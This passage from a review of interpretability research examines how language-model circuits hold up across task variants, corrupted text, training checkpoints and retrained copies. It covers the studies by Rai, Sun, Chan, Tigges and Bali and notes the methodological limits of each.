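| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs involve 272 transfers, of which 100 failed. If every transferred circuit were as faithful as the local one, at most about seven would have failed at this threshold. Some shortfalls were very large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth item's own circuit.

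Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed both ways as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms within one task. Three of the seven came from the indirect-object task, where replacing people's names with single letters failed both ways in all three models.

That conclusion needs more support, because the noise floor covers only the choice of test prompts and not the search, which would return a somewhat different circuit if repeated on the same variant. Circuits from two halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs.

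In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that name the giver first scored 0.85 on the standard mixture of name orders and 0.77 on the letter prompts, although its search used no letter prompts. The circuits found on those two variants scored 0.73 and 0.83 on their own prompts but failed to transfer to each other's. The giver-first circuit also outscored the circuits found on passive sentences, three-person sentences and sentences with filler text, on those circuits' own prompts. At least some of the failures in GPT-2 small may therefore mean that one search found a better circuit than another, rather than that the model changed its method. Comparing the circuits from the two halves of each variant on the same test prompts would give a more suitable floor.

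A circuit that works on two sets of prompts isn't proof of a shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has excellent faithfulness scores, but 70% of its edges belong to only one of the two separate circuits, so someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. Their clustering method separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

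These experiments test whether the explanation survives. The models could still do the tasks, but nobody checked whether individual heads had kept their roles.

### Stable circuits and generalisation

If a model uses one general method for a task, its circuit should stay much the same from one part of the task to another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether models with more stable circuits also generalise better. He avoids the problem of choosing a cut-off by giving every edge e a score instead of including or excluding it:

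c(e) = average over prompts of (measure without e − measure with the full model)

He then ranks the edges by score for each subtask and calculates the rank correlation between subtasks. A correlation of 1 means the edges have the same order of importance for both subtasks.

Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the scores in Gemma-2-2B formed roughly five groups. Sums with the longer number first fell into a different group from sums with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model also solved 70% of sums in which a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

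Low stability isn't always a bad sign. In phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding parentheses to expressions made only of "not", "True" and "False" changed the circuit, and accuracy fell by 40%, even though the parentheses should have made no difference. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "not True and False" is false. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy held up better. A stability score is therefore useful only if we already know whether the correct method should change.

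The evidence is also correlational. In the addition experiment, the behaviour and the ranking of the edges changed together, but longer numbers could make addition harder and alter the edge scores without either effect causing the other. Showing that an unstable circuit caused the errors would require intervening on the circuit. Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability on a test of sports knowledge. But he divided those prompts at random, so the result shows that circuits varied less between samples, not that they carried over to a new kind of question.

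### Corrupted text

Real prompts contain typing errors and missing or misplaced words. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted Wikipedia passages in six ways, including typos, random tokens, synonyms and shuffled text, and measured how GPT-2's heads responded. They scored all 144 heads for familiar functions such as induction and copying, rather than testing one known circuit.

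Replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised GPT-2's average prediction error from 3.9 to 8.6, and shuffling 30% of them raised it to 6.0. GPT-2 therefore became much worse at predicting text in general, although random tokens may raise the error partly because they are unpredictable.

Heads with higher induction scores tended to spread their attention more widely after corruption, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61 depending on the type of corruption. After shuffling, the correlation for previous-token heads was −0.67, so these heads tended to stay more focused than others, as one would expect of heads that find their target by position rather than by recognising a word. However, Chan and colleagues say that these correlations don't establish a causal role for any type of head.

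They also used activation patching to restore one head at a time, which does measure each head's causal effect on the prediction. Restoring heads with higher copying scores tended to recover more of the lost performance, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. After accounting for each head's layer and the size of its weights, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.51.

Each recovery figure comes from an intervention, but the link between copying and recovery is a correlation across heads. Heads that copy may share some other property that explains the recovery. A researcher could test this by restoring only the part of each head's output that copies words and checking whether it accounts for the recovery. The patching experiment also doesn't show whether the copying heads kept their roles under corruption, because patching restores their clean outputs.

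Random corruption also understates how badly a model can fail. Chan and colleagues chose replacement tokens to increase the error as much as possible, and in all six models they tested, these tokens did more damage than random ones in the same positions. A circuit can likewise perform far worse on its worst prompts than it does on average.

### Changing heads during training

Training changes all of a model's weights, which ablation leaves alone. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

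Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of every size, during or just before the models learned the indirect-object task. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped continuing sequences such as days of the week, just as head 11.0 got better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep it stable, but they did not test this.

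To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads change the answer. At each checkpoint, they first identified the heads that currently behaved like members of each class, then used path patching to calculate

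share = (effect of ablating the class) / (effect of ablating everything that could influence the same step)

The shares stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads gained or lost a role. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Results were similar in larger models, though these used duplicate-token heads and Pythia-160M did not.

Copy-suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but the same mechanism helps Pythia. In Pythia, both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

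The behaviour therefore survived further training, while the roles moved between heads. A description in terms of classes of heads stayed accurate, but a list of head numbers from an early checkpoint would have become wrong. The shares are a coarse measure, because a step could stay at 70% while whatever provides the other 30% changes completely. The study also used only 70 indirect-object prompts and one family of models. Some of the change in circuits between checkpoints may come from the search rather than training, since EAP-IG can return different circuits even for an unchanged model.

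Tigges and colleagues studied only pre-training. Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on a narrower set of examples, so it could change the circuit for one task much more than the same amount of general text would. Tigges and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models by Prakash and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms for keeping track of entities. That result doesn't necessarily extend to compression. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely and pruning deletes some of them, so both can damage a circuit without any further training to repair it. The same checks would work after fine-tuning or compression. A researcher would first measure performance on the task, then score every head for its function again, and finally compare the old circuit with a new one.

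### Training the same model again

A model retrained from different random starting weights might learn the same heads or solve the same tasks with different ones. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models retrained this way for 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. The configurations had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, and some had no MLPs. They trained 50 copies of each smaller configuration and five of each 12-layer one, which had the same architecture as GPT-2 small.

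They can't compare head 5.3 in one copy directly with head 5.3 in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Instead, they look for the head in the same layer that attends most similarly:

stability(h) = average over other copies of [ max over heads h′ in the same layer of sim(h, h′) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two heads' full tables of attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. It is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same positions.

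Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through, a range that in GPT-2 small includes the induction and S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Bali and colleagues also found that in later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

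Layers with larger query weights were less stable, so Bali and colleagues trained matching models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that steadily shrinks weights during training. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while prediction quality barely changed. The gains were small in shallow models with MLPs.

Stability also fell sharply as prompt length increased from 5 tokens to 50. Bali and colleagues attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact, but the measure may explain part of it. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first. They agree only at the first token, which can attend only to itself, and at the second, whose previous token is the first. Their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4, for a 5-token prompt and 2/50, or 0.04, for a 50-token one. Short prompts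 therefore make unrelated heads look more alike. This can't by itself explain the dip in the middle layers, because the prompts were the same for every layer.

The measure also covers only where a head reads, so two heads with a similarity of 1 might not do the same job. The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with a different statistic, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

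After retraining, the models in these experiments could still predict text, and their attention patterns survived well in some layers and less well in others. The experiments don't test whether any circuit survived. The Pythia results suggest that the same classes of heads could reappear in different places. Searching for the indirect-object circuit in each retrained copy of GPT-2 small would test this directly.
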